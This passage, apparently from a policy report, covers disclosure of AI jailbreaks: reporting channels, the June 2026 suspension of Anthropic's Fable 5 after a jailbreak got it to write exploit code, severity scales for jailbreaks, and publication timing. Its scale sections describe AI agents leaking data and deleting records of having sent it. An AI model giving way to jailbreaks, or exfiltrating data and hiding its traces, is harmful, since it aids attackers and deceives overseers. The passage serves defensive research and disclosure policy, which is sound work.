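The site asks at the start whether the problem involves sexual images of children. If it does, the site directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities and doesn't accept the material. Zhu and colleagues found that many existing systems gave no such guidance, so a well-meaning person could break the law by attaching proof.

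FLARE-AI launched as a demonstration and delivered reports directly to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For all the others, users had to download their report and send it themselves. Its creators had consulted Anthropic and Google on the design, but that doesn't necessarily mean either company had promised to act on the reports.

#### What CERT/CC can add

One of the connections is to VINCE, the CERT Coordination Center's existing platform for coordinating disclosure. Staff at Carnegie Mellon University linked it to FLARE-AI, according to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. AI security specialists will review each report that arrives this way. If they think it deserves wider attention, they will arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that have built products on the same models.

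Those other companies are easy to miss. The biologist might think of the famous chatbots but not of a small firm that has built a laboratory tool on one of the same models. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads threat analysis at the institute that runs the centre, points out that someone who finds a problem in one system usually isn't checking whether others share it. CERT/CC can look across the market and contact firms the finder has never heard of.

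McIlvenny also says that the centre can give an AI flaw a number in the main international catalogue of vulnerabilities and publish a note about it. This works best for product flaws, such as an assistant that leaks private files. A jailbreak that gets a model to give dangerous biological information fits the catalogue's definition less well, but CERT/CC's April 2025 warning showed that it will handle jailbreaks.

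The centre is more useful for spreading a report of a jailbreak than for getting the problem fixed. It can tell an AI company about the jailbreak and publish a warning, but it can't make the company change its model. It also can't inspect a hosted model from the inside to see whether a repair has worked.

#### Sharing between the companies

AI companies can also pass reports to one another. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has arranged an agreement for sharing them. A researcher could report a jailbreak to one member, which would alert the others. This might be faster than going through an outside coordinator, since the companies' own specialists could exchange working examples and advice on how to block them.

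Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the agreement more and to publish how much they use it. Without those figures, the biologist can't tell whether Google has heard about a jailbreak sent to Anthropic. The agreement also doesn't help with companies outside the Forum, or with the many firms that build products on members' models, so a finder who isn't bound by an NDA should still contact each affected company directly.

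A US government clearinghouse may eventually handle reports too. Recent federal initiatives have called for one for AI cybersecurity, to improve how people find, confirm and repair vulnerabilities. Carnegie Mellon University describes FLARE-AI and CERT/CC as possible parts of that process. The clearinghouse's name suggests a focus on cyberattacks, so it might not handle the biologist's jailbreak even if the government builds it.

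#### An independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation, which is more ambitious than a shared form. It would accept reports all year, check submitters' identities, and ask outside specialists whether the model's answers are really dangerous. It would then notify every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time, and give the companies a limited time to fix the problem. It could also securely store examples that all the companies could use to train their classifiers. Afterwards it would help the finder publish, and pay a reward from a fund that the companies had contributed to.

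This would give the biologist a single set of confidentiality terms, and no company could bury the report or prevent a competitor from hearing about it. A company with no jailbreak programme could join without building its own system for sorting reports. Sharing the cost of sorting might appeal to smaller developers in particular.

The companies would still have some power over the organisation, because they would pay for it and could leave. A fund with many contributors would reduce this power, since no single company could easily punish an unwelcome finding. But companies don't have to join at present, and those with the weakest reporting channels may be the least willing to.

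Telling everybody at once is also dangerous. The disclosure of the PHP flaws showed how information can leak when many organisations hold it, and a working jailbreak for dangerous biology would do more harm in the wrong hands than most software bugs. A clearinghouse that stored hundreds of such jailbreaks would attract spies and criminals. It could reduce the danger by first sending each company only a general description and a way to test its own model. The full prompts and answers could then go to the few specialists who need them to fix the problem.

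## Who decides how serious a jailbreak is?

Whoever receives a report of a jailbreak has to judge how dangerous it is before deciding how fast to act and whom to warn. Usually the company judges alone, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that companies contest the severity of findings even from testers they know well. In June 2026 the US government made its own assessment of a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic disagreed, and the public lost access to the model for nearly three weeks.

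### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied. In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several private organisations had also spent thousands of hours trying to break them, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

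Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past the safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned US officials. They had reason to take the warning seriously, because Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service and is one of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing.

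On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, whether they were inside or outside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The US had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

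Most public information about the government's reasons is second-hand. CNAS reports that officials had heard of jailbreaks by researchers at several companies besides Amazon, and that the administration described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS also reports that the Commerce Department issued the order when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. This suggests that officials first gave the company a chance to act on its own. Anthropic did not mention such a request in its statement, and the two sides were still negotiating two weeks later.

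Anthropic responded publicly the same evening, saying that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It said the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. The company warned that applying the same standard to every leading developer would essentially stop new model releases. It accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

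Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested the report's findings on other models. Several weaker ones, including its Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had allowed only routine defensive work, which Fable 5 blocked as part of its safety margin.

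Disclosure specialist Katie Moussouris reviewed parts of the Amazon report and took a similar view of the behaviour, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* Her opinion is useful because she had no model of her own to defend, and she has criticised Anthropic for blocking too much defensive work.

These comparisons are good evidence that the answers in the report gave attackers nothing new. They are weaker evidence that the technique was harmless, because a tester who uses a model on software with easy flaws will find easy flaws, however capable the model is. To find out whether the technique was dangerous, someone had to try it on software whose flaws only Fable 5's underlying model could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's unusual abilities, but few people outside the company and the government could check this while the model was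 offline.

Officials therefore had some reason to be cautious on 12 June. A credible company had sent them a report on a model whose maker considered it better than almost any human at finding and exploiting flaws. They could not have known from a few examples how far the bypass went, but they could have asked for the comparison with other models before issuing the order. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has specialists who test models for this kind of risk. Neither Anthropic's account nor CNAS's mentions CAISI testing the Amazon technique before the order.

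### What the new filter achieved

On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, it says, the model may give some information but not enough detail to help an attacker. This second claim matters because someone who can keep trying will eventually get past a filter that fails 1% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give about a 63% chance of at least one success.

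The 99% figure comes from Anthropic. Resilient Cyber reports that CAISI independently verified it, but Anthropic's announcement says only that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. That is reassuring about the safeguards in general, but it doesn't confirm a success rate against one technique.

Anthropic doesn't say how many extra false alarms the classifier causes during everyday coding, so outsiders can't judge whether its benefit justifies them. The company blocked the technique without accepting that it was dangerous, so the model's return didn't settle who had been right about how serious the technique was.

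### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Much of the dispute was about the word "narrow". Anthropic distinguishes between minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks. Minor ones work only on requests inside the safety margin. It generally rates even harmful narrow jailbreaks as low to moderate in severity, because an attacker can do only one thing with each.

In a cyberattack with many steps, a narrow jailbreak is usually less serious than a universal one. The attacker may need to find a flaw, write an exploit, get further into the network and hide the evidence, and a jailbreak that helps with one step leaves them to do the rest some other way. But an attacker who already has the other skills may need help with only one step. A narrow jailbreak that gets a model to find one unknown flaw in software used by millions of companies could do more damage than a universal one that yields mediocre advice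 on everything.

People also use "universal" to mean different things. CNAS distinguishes between jailbreaks that work for a single prompt, for many prompts on one subject, and across several subjects, such as hacking and biological weapons. A technique that unlocked every kind of cyberattack but nothing else would count as universal in Anthropic's statements about Fable 5, but would fall in the middle CNAS category. A company that announces "no universal jailbreak" should therefore specify which subjects it means.

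CNAS would separately judge a jailbreak's depth, meaning whether it works only for a single question and answer, through a longer conversation, or throughout an extended task in which the model acts by itself. CNAS reports, citing Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with the model within hours and extended it to longer work by an AI agent within days. Judging depth separately is useful because a jailbreak extended in this way can help an attacker much more without covering any more subjects.

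Some narrow jailbreaks will always exist. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, as Resilient Cyber explains. Since every model can therefore be jailbroken, a government can't sensibly withdraw one just because someone has found a jailbreak. It needs some way to judge severity, which the proof doesn't provide because it doesn't cover how much effort the next jailbreak will take or how much harm it could do.

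### How the severity scale works

When Anthropic relaunched Fable 5, it proposed a shared framework for grading the severity of jailbreaks, which it had begun drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. In early July, Anthropic published the first version as the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The scale covers only cyberattacks, so it would not help anyone grade a jailbreak for dangerous biology.

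A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes, which Anthropic defines as follows:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for answers that match an expert's work or greatly speed up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses them.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores 0.
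- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique in the first place.

The first and third are easy to confuse. Capability gain concerns knowledge of hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns knowledge of how to prompt AI models. A jailbreak that gives expert hackers something new but takes weeks of careful prompting to reproduce would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation. Capability gain also depends on the quality of the model's answers. If the model produces 50 supposed flaws and only two are real, an attacker needs the expertise to tell which two, so the gain is smaller.

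The reviewer scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the reviewer stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0 (informational). Otherwise the reviewer adds the four scores, and the total determines the level: low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

The reviewer can then use judgement to raise the level but never to lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of good reasons to raise it. The jailbreak may have produced a single answer dangerous enough to require a response by itself, the company may have no quick way to block the technique, or the jailbreak may become much worse when combined with another known problem. The rule makes it harder for a company to dismiss an inconvenient score after calculating it, but it doesn't stop the company from choosing low scores for the four axes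 in the first place.

In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Mitchell (2026) reports two of Anthropic's examples, one from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A harmless exercise in SQL injection, a well-known way of inserting commands into a website's database, is rated CJS-0 because it comes from common tutorials.

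The Amazon finding would also score at or near zero on Anthropic's own test results, since every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit. The scale therefore gives the most weight to the argument Anthropic had just made against the government. That doesn't make the argument bad, but a government official could fairly ask whether a scale drafted by someone else would also have stopped scoring at the first axis.

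### Log4Shell in 2021 and now

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free component that a great many programs use to record their activity. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Dark Reading's *How Risky Is the Log4J Vulnerability?* (2021) reports that it scored 10.0, the maximum, on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for software flaws.

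Suppose someone had jailbroken a capable AI model in December 2021 and used it to find this flaw when no other tool or model could. The capability gain would have been very high, because even an expert would have learned something extremely valuable. The other axes would depend on the technique. Breadth would be zero if it worked only for this flaw, and discoverability would be zero if it took a specialist months to develop. The sum might then look moderate, even though the jailbreak had revealed one of the worst software flaws in years. A reviewer could correct this by raising the level, since Anthropic lists a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as one reason to do so.

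Now suppose someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds the same flaw. Every scanner already detects Log4Shell and its details are public, so the capability gain is zero. Scoring stops at CJS-0, even if the technique works on the first attempt and is widely shared online. The model behaves the same way in both cases, but the tools available to everyone else have changed.

Log4Shell still scores 10.0 on CVSS. The two results are compatible because the scales measure different things. The flaw is as severe as it was in 2021 for anyone whose server runs an old copy of Log4j, but a jailbreak that points it out no longer helps an attacker.

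The score of zero is reliable only if the reviewer has tested more than the one example. A model might identify Log4Shell because its training data described it, or it might work out the flaw from the code. In the second case, the same technique could find an unknown flaw in another program. The reviewer can't tell which happened from the answer alone, and has to try the technique on code unfamiliar to the model. Evidence from such a test was also missing in the first days of the Fable 5 dispute.

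### When rival models catch up

Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools makes sense for a decision about one model. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere for free, withdrawing Fable 5 barely hinders the attacker but deprives everyone else of a useful model. But it also means a jailbreak can become less severe without anyone fixing it. If a company does nothing about a CJS-3 report for eight months, the jailbreak may drop to CJS-1 because competitors' new models offer the same help. A score therefore needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison.

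The comparison can also become circular. Suppose two companies release equally capable models in the same week, and a single jailbreak makes both of them write exploits that no earlier tool could write. Each company could point to the other's model and report that its own adds no capability, even though attackers had gained a great deal.

To avoid this, reviewers could compare the jailbroken model only with tools that work without a jailbreak. Anthropic did so in June, when it stressed that other models could find the flaws in the Amazon report without a bypass. Its draft scale doesn't require this, because it refers to scanners, public exploit tools and comparable public resources, and leaves open whether a rival's jailbroken model counts as one of them.

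The gap matters because some rivals' safeguards are cheap to defeat. FAR.AI, the testing organisation that Adam Gleave runs, measured what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reported that the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had withstood FAR.AI's attacks, but that an attacker could defeat those of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. If jailbroken models count towards the comparison, the companies with the weakest safeguards would lower the severity of everyone else's jailbreaks, at least for tasks their own models can do.

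Another scale goes the other way. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, gives jailbreak techniques a score from 0 to 10, and 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* sets out the formula:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested companies whose models the technique affects, and BM is the share of tested models it affects. The other two variables measure how well the technique adapts to different subjects and how dangerous the answers are. All four run from 0 to 1. A technique that works on models from one of five companies earns 0.5 points for BV, and one that works on models from all five earns 2.5. A jailbreak that affects the whole industry therefore scores higher with 0DIN, while on Anthropic's scale that same breadth could reduce its score to zero.

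Each approach suits a different decision. Officials deciding whether to withdraw one model need to know what that model adds. A coordinator deciding how many companies to warn, and how urgently, learns more from 0DIN's score. A coordinator who used Anthropic's scale instead might ignore the jailbreaks that affect the most people.

### Secrecy and the sum

On the discoverability axis, a technique is more severe if it is public than if it is confidential. This is reasonable up to a point, because more people can use a public technique. But while a company may know that its own reporter has kept quiet, it can't know whether a criminal group has found the same technique. A low discoverability score is therefore an estimate that nobody else has the technique, and that estimate gets less reliable over time.

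The draft is also unclear about techniques that are easy to find but still private. Anthropic would give a full score to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public, and 0 to one that takes months of specialist work "and/or" that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. A simple trick that one honest researcher has reported privately fits both descriptions. The full score seems right, because other people will probably find the trick too, but a company that wanted a lower rating could choose 0.

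Adding the scores creates another problem. Suppose all four axes run from 0 to 4, as the first does, and compare two invented jailbreaks. One is a secret and difficult method that gives experts new abilities for many kinds of attack. The other is a widely known, effortless trick that helps beginners a little with a few simple attacks.

| Jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Sum |
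|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret expert method | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Famous beginner's trick | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

The trick is rated more serious than the expert method, though most security staff would probably worry more about the expert method, especially if they thought a hostile government might discover it. The reviewer could raise the expert method's level but could not lower the trick's.

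Scores can be added even though each level is supposed to be several times worse than the last. If every extra point on any axis doubled the danger, adding points would be the same as multiplying dangers. The trick, which scores two points more than the expert method, would then be four times as dangerous.

But the result depends heavily on the assumption that a point means the same on every axis, and Anthropic offers no evidence for it. If a point of capability gain quadrupled the danger, and a point on any other axis still doubled it, the expert method would be twice as dangerous as the trick. Anthropic is honest that the scale is logarithmic only "in spirit", but that gives a reviewer little reason to trust small differences in the total. The company could improve the scale by checking it against past jailbreaks that independent experts had already ranked.

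The rule about zero capability gain prevents the worst mistakes of this kind. Without it, a well-known, effortless jailbreak that produced nothing of value could still score 8 points or more on the other three axes.

### What the software scale got wrong

CVSS scores the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. Software companies, security teams and regulators have shared this scale for nearly two decades, and Anthropic cites it as a model for rating jailbreaks. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains the scale, and vendors and others use it to score individual flaws. Resilient Cyber supports a similar scale for jailbreaks but warns that organisations relied far too much on the CVSS number.

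The basic CVSS score describes how bad a flaw could be in theory. It leaves out whether anyone is attacking the flaw, whether the affected machine is connected to the internet, and what the machine does. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone reduced risk no more than choosing them at random, though US federal agencies based their repair deadlines on that severity for years. CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, has now replaced that system with a set of questions that cover more of the circumstances. Another tool, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the chance that attackers will use a particular flaw in the next 30 days.

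Anthropic's scale avoids one of these faults, since it compares the jailbreak with what attackers have now. But none of its four axes covers whether anyone is using the jailbreak, so a reviewer who followed only the scoring rules might rate a jailbreak the same whether it had been used in ten attacks or none. Active use does appear in the company's description of its response. Anthropic promises to start on a preliminary fix immediately for the most severe class of jailbreaks, and its example is one that criminals are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks.

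A jailbreak's severity also depends on how the model is used. Resilient Cyber points out that a jailbreak of a customer service chatbot is very different from the same jailbreak of a model that can change a company's live systems. Anthropic can't score severity for every customer's use, so each business would have to adjust the level for its own product, which few bothered to do with CVSS.

Testers could directly score the harm done by AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a scale from L0 to L6 based on the worst action recorded in an agent's logs during an attack. At L0, the agent completes only what its user asked for or refuses the attacker's instruction. At L6, it might send private material to an outside address and then delete the record of sending it. The level depends on factors such as whether the agent used special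 privileges, went beyond its authorised task, or did something irreversible.

The researchers applied this to AgentDojo, a standard set of tests in which attackers try to hijack agents. No attack achieved its full goal against one defence, so it had a perfect record by the usual count of successful attacks. But the agent still leaked something across a boundary it should have respected. Grades from a panel of leading AI models mostly matched the scores computed from the logs, but the models were all weaker at grading attacks that escalated step by step, so a company shouldn't leave the grading to them alone.

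Logs are more objective than a reviewer's estimate of capability gain, but they only record what happened in one test, and the Fable 5 dispute was about what an attacker could do next. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* therefore usefully supplements Anthropic's scale for agents but does not replace it.

### Companies that grade themselves

Anthropic and its partners are writing a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, and a company that used it would be scoring its own models. The company would avoid work and embarrassment by giving a low score, and in the worst case a high score might now lead a government to withdraw the product. Resilient Cyber argues that such a scale will have the same credibility problem as a software company's private system for scoring its own flaws.

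Outsiders would struggle to check a company's score, as they do with its other claims about a hosted model. The capability gain is especially hard to check because a proper test involves trying to get dangerous answers out of the model, which the company can refuse to allow. A finder who has signed a non-disclosure agreement also can't publish a rival score.

FAR.AI's leaderboard shows that outsiders can measure some things without the company's cooperation in scoring. Its result for Fable 5, published four weeks after the relaunch, supports Anthropic's view that the safeguards are strong. FAR.AI also does testing for many of the large developers, so it isn't entirely independent, though it still published poor results for two of them. But the leaderboard measures the cost of breaking a model, which doesn't show how serious a particular jailbreak is.

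Resilient Cyber would prefer a body that already has members from many sectors to take over the scale. Its first choice is OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security risks, which is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). The system was at version 0.8 when Resilient Cyber wrote about it. It covers AI security risks in general, including tampering with training data, with an initial focus on agents. The founding members include people from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA), Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Resilient Cyber's writer is also a founding member, so has an interest in its success. The companies would still have influence if the scale moved to OWASP, but they would have to argue their case to people who don't work for them.

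CNAS proposes that two government bodies, CAISI and the NSA, receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce them, try variants on models from across the industry and judge their severity. They would use four axes: universality, depth, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. The last two resemble Anthropic's capability gain and discoverability. The response would depend on the severity, ranging from a simple repair through identity checks to cutting off public access. The government could also help likely victims strengthen their defences, which no AI company can do by changing its model.

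This would solve the problem of access, since government testers already work with the leading models before release. It would also have given the Commerce Department a technical assessment on 12 June. But the government is an interested party too. CAISI is part of the department that issued the order, and its staff might find it hard to report that their superiors had overreacted. Publishing the criteria and the reasons for each decision would help. However, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a related framework for evaluating what the most advanced models can do but decided not to release it publicly.

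The companies have moved faster than either alternative. In November 2026 their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, proposed a CVSS-style scale that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). Those factors closely match the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. Support from the Forum would reduce the risk that every developer invents its own scale, which Resilient Cyber considers the worst outcome. It would not resolve the objection about self-grading, because the Forum's members are the companies whose models people jailbreak.

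In late November, Anthropic still described its scale as an early draft on its page. Before treating any such scale as a standard, companies could test it by having an internal group and an external group with equal access score the same jailbreaks separately. If the external group's scores were regularly higher, governments would know how far to adjust the company's scores upward.

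## How much of a finding should be published, and when?

A finder who has reported a jailbreak still has to decide what to tell everyone else. The options range from announcing only that a model's safeguards failed to posting a prompt that anyone can paste into a chat box. The announcement is often enough to warn users and embarrass the company, while an attacker mostly wants the prompt, so for most jailbreaks it makes sense to publish the announcement and withhold the prompt. The timing is harder to settle, especially when the company repairs the flaw slowly or can't repair it at all.

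### What publication achieves

Publishing a finding gives the company a reason to fix the problem. Without publication, a company can leave a jailbreak unfixed for months and lose no customers, because none of them know about it. Publication also lets users protect themselves, for example by choosing another product.

Researchers need details to check one another's work. If a paper reports that a secret prompt succeeds 90% of the time, readers can't tell whether the prompt is that effective or the researchers counted vague answers as harmful. Details also help people build defences. Peng and colleagues needed only one successful example of each jailbreak technique to train a strong classifier, but a company that never sees an example can't do the same.

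Too much secrecy can also backfire. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an independent researcher who recently made six Microsoft flaws public, and treat the case as a warning to vendors against excessive legal threats or broken promises. A researcher who expects to publish something eventually has less reason to publish everything at once.

### What it costs

The main risk of publishing a finding is that it could help attackers. According to reports cited by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosives and plan attacks, and Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks.

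Both sides of the debate can cite these reports. If attackers already have jailbreaks, publishing another one helps them less. But a group that teaches jailbreaking presumably also looks for new material, and a working prompt saves it the hardest part of the work.

The harm from publishing a finding also depends on how quickly the company can respond. If the company blocks a published jailbreak the next morning, attackers have had one night to use it, but if the jailbreak works on an open-weight model, they can use it for as long as they keep a copy of the model.

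### Why AI may differ from software

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) analyses when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. It argues that AI researchers borrowed their ideas about openness from software security without checking whether the two fields were alike.

An attacker gains little from a publication if they would have discovered the same thing anyway or heard it from another attacker, or if they can't understand or apply it. Publication therefore most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range of skill that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Ready-made attack code extends this range to beginners. By the same reasoning, a working jailbreak prompt helps many more people than a description of the idea behind it.

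Defenders gain most from publication if they didn't already know about the problem, if more people start working on it as a result, and if a good solution exists that can reach everyone at risk. Software often meets the last condition, because a vendor can write a patch within weeks and send it out over the internet.

In other fields, publication helps defenders much less. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing the locks building by building. Nuclear engineering is an extreme case, since the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

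Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI was often closer to these examples than to software, because people can misuse it to exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. The attack worked because people trust a familiar voice, and nobody can patch that. Software that detects fake voices might help, but using it could mean monitoring phone calls, and it would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also train their systems to evade it.

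Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish a result should ask what decision they would want their whole field to make. They reject the common argument that someone else would soon publish the same result, because every researcher in a field could make it.

They tentatively concluded that publication would increase misuse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They considered only the effects on security, so publication might still be worthwhile for its other benefits.

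Shevlane and Dafoe's argument applies only partly to jailbreaks. Most of their examples are new abilities, such as imitating a voice, whereas a jailbreak is a flaw in a particular product. A company that hosts its own model can block the jailbreak for every customer at once, which is even easier than distributing a software patch. They also overstated how well software patches work when they wrote that patches fully resolve the flaw, as the failed fixes for Node.js packages and the Linux kernel show. But their argument is strong for jailbreaks of open-weight models, and for the harmful answers a jailbreak produces, because a later fix cannot take those answers back.

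### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest version, calling this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". It feared that people would use the larger versions to generate fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released a medium-sized version in May and the two largest later that year.

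Critics also drew comparisons with software security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that a malicious person could do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out to Shevlane and Dafoe that software embargoes often last only about a month. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, at first criticised the delay by arguing that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published a language model in full, he accepted that it posed dangers but argued that these made openness more important.

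The comparison with an embargo is loose, because an embargo gives a vendor time to write a fix, and there was no fix to write for GPT-2. OpenAI was mainly waiting to see what people did with the smaller versions. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, gave "minimal evidence of misuse" as one of several reasons for releasing the rest. The lack of evidence could mean that the delay prevented misuse or that there was little to prevent.

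Staging is still useful for anything that the publisher can't take back. OpenAI could have stopped after any stage, but it couldn't have recalled the full model once it was released. A finder can do something similar by first publishing a general account of a jailbreak and adding details later if they seem safe.

### What happened when people published software flaws

Economists have studied when to publish software flaws for more than 20 years. Arora, Telang and Xu, in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled a public body that decides how long a vendor has to write a patch before the flaw becomes public. They concluded that setting a deadline is better than either permanent secrecy or instant publication. A body such as CERT/CC can choose a deadline short enough to make the vendor hurry.

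Two of the three, with other colleagues, then tested whether disclosure does make vendors patch faster. They estimated that it made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release its patch at any given moment. The blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted some of the group's raw data, on flaws from 2001 to 2003, and the curve did not support the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. But a simple plot like this can't separate the effect of publicity from the reasons some flaws became public, such as a finder losing patience with a slow vendor.

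Economists in the same group also studied attacks on 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so attacks are easy to recognise. The records covered 328 randomly chosen flaws over nine weeks between November 2002 and December 2003. Publishing a secret flaw without a patch added about 0.74 attacks per computer per day. Releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by about 0.48, and publishing a flaw together with its patch added about 0.25.

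Attackers also seemed to learn from patches. On average, the first attack came 16 days after publication when a patch was available and 40 days after publication when one wasn't.

These numbers are fragile because only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks. When the economists used another statistical method, they found that publication added only 0.11 attacks a day, and that a patch for a public flaw added 0.17 rather than reducing attacks. Publication increased attacks under both methods, so that result is more reliable than the effect of patches. But the honeypots recorded only attempts, and many real computers may have been safe by the time an attack arrived. The 90 minutes attackers needed for the WordPress flaw in 2026 also suggests that they have become much faster since then.

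A later study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws that finders published in full with flaws they disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner, spread faster and reach more of the possible targets. According to a summary for Temple University's information systems course MIS 9003, full disclosure did not change the total volume of attacks, but it shortened the period in which the flaw was useful to attackers.

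An early burst of attacks is dangerous when thousands of organisations each have to install a patch. It may matter less for a hosted model, where the company can respond for everyone, unless a short burst can do irreversible damage. A few hours of expert help with a biological weapon could do far more harm than a few hours of abusive messages.

### A simple calculation

Whether it is safer to publish a jailbreak or keep it private depends partly on how likely attackers are to find it by themselves. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters.

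Suppose only the finder and the company know about a jailbreak. Attackers rediscover it at a rate of *r* per day, so a rate of 0.01 means roughly a 1% chance each day. A private fix takes *F* days. If attackers find the jailbreak on day 10 and the fix arrives on day 30, they can use it for 20 days. If they don't find it before the fix, they can't use it at all. Averaging over all the possibilities gives:

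Expected exposure = F − (1 − e^(−rF))/r

The chance that the jailbreak is still secret after *t* days is e^(−rt). Adding up this chance over the *F* days before the fix gives the second term, the expected number of those days on which attackers don't have the jailbreak. Subtracting it from *F* gives the expected number of days on which they have it.

Suppose publishing the jailbreak would embarrass the company into fixing it within five days. Attackers would have the jailbreak for those five days. The table compares this with reporting it privately, for fixes that take different lengths of time.

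| Rediscovery rate | Private fix in 7 days | Private fix in 30 days | Private fix in 60 days | Publication, then a fix in 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per day | 0.2 days exposed | 4.1 days | 14.9 days | 5 days |
| 0.02 per day | 0.5 days exposed | 7.4 days | 25.1 days | 5 days |

With a 30-day fix, secrecy is slightly better at the lower rate and publication is better at the higher one. The two are equally good at a rate of about 0.0125. Hardly any finder could estimate the rate that precisely, so the calculation can't settle a close case.

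The speed of the private fix has a much larger effect. Repairing the jailbreak privately within a week works far better than publishing at either rate, while taking two months works far worse. This supports the economists' case for a deadline. Finders can start by reporting privately, and the prospect of publication gives the company a reason to finish the repair early.

#### When no fix exists

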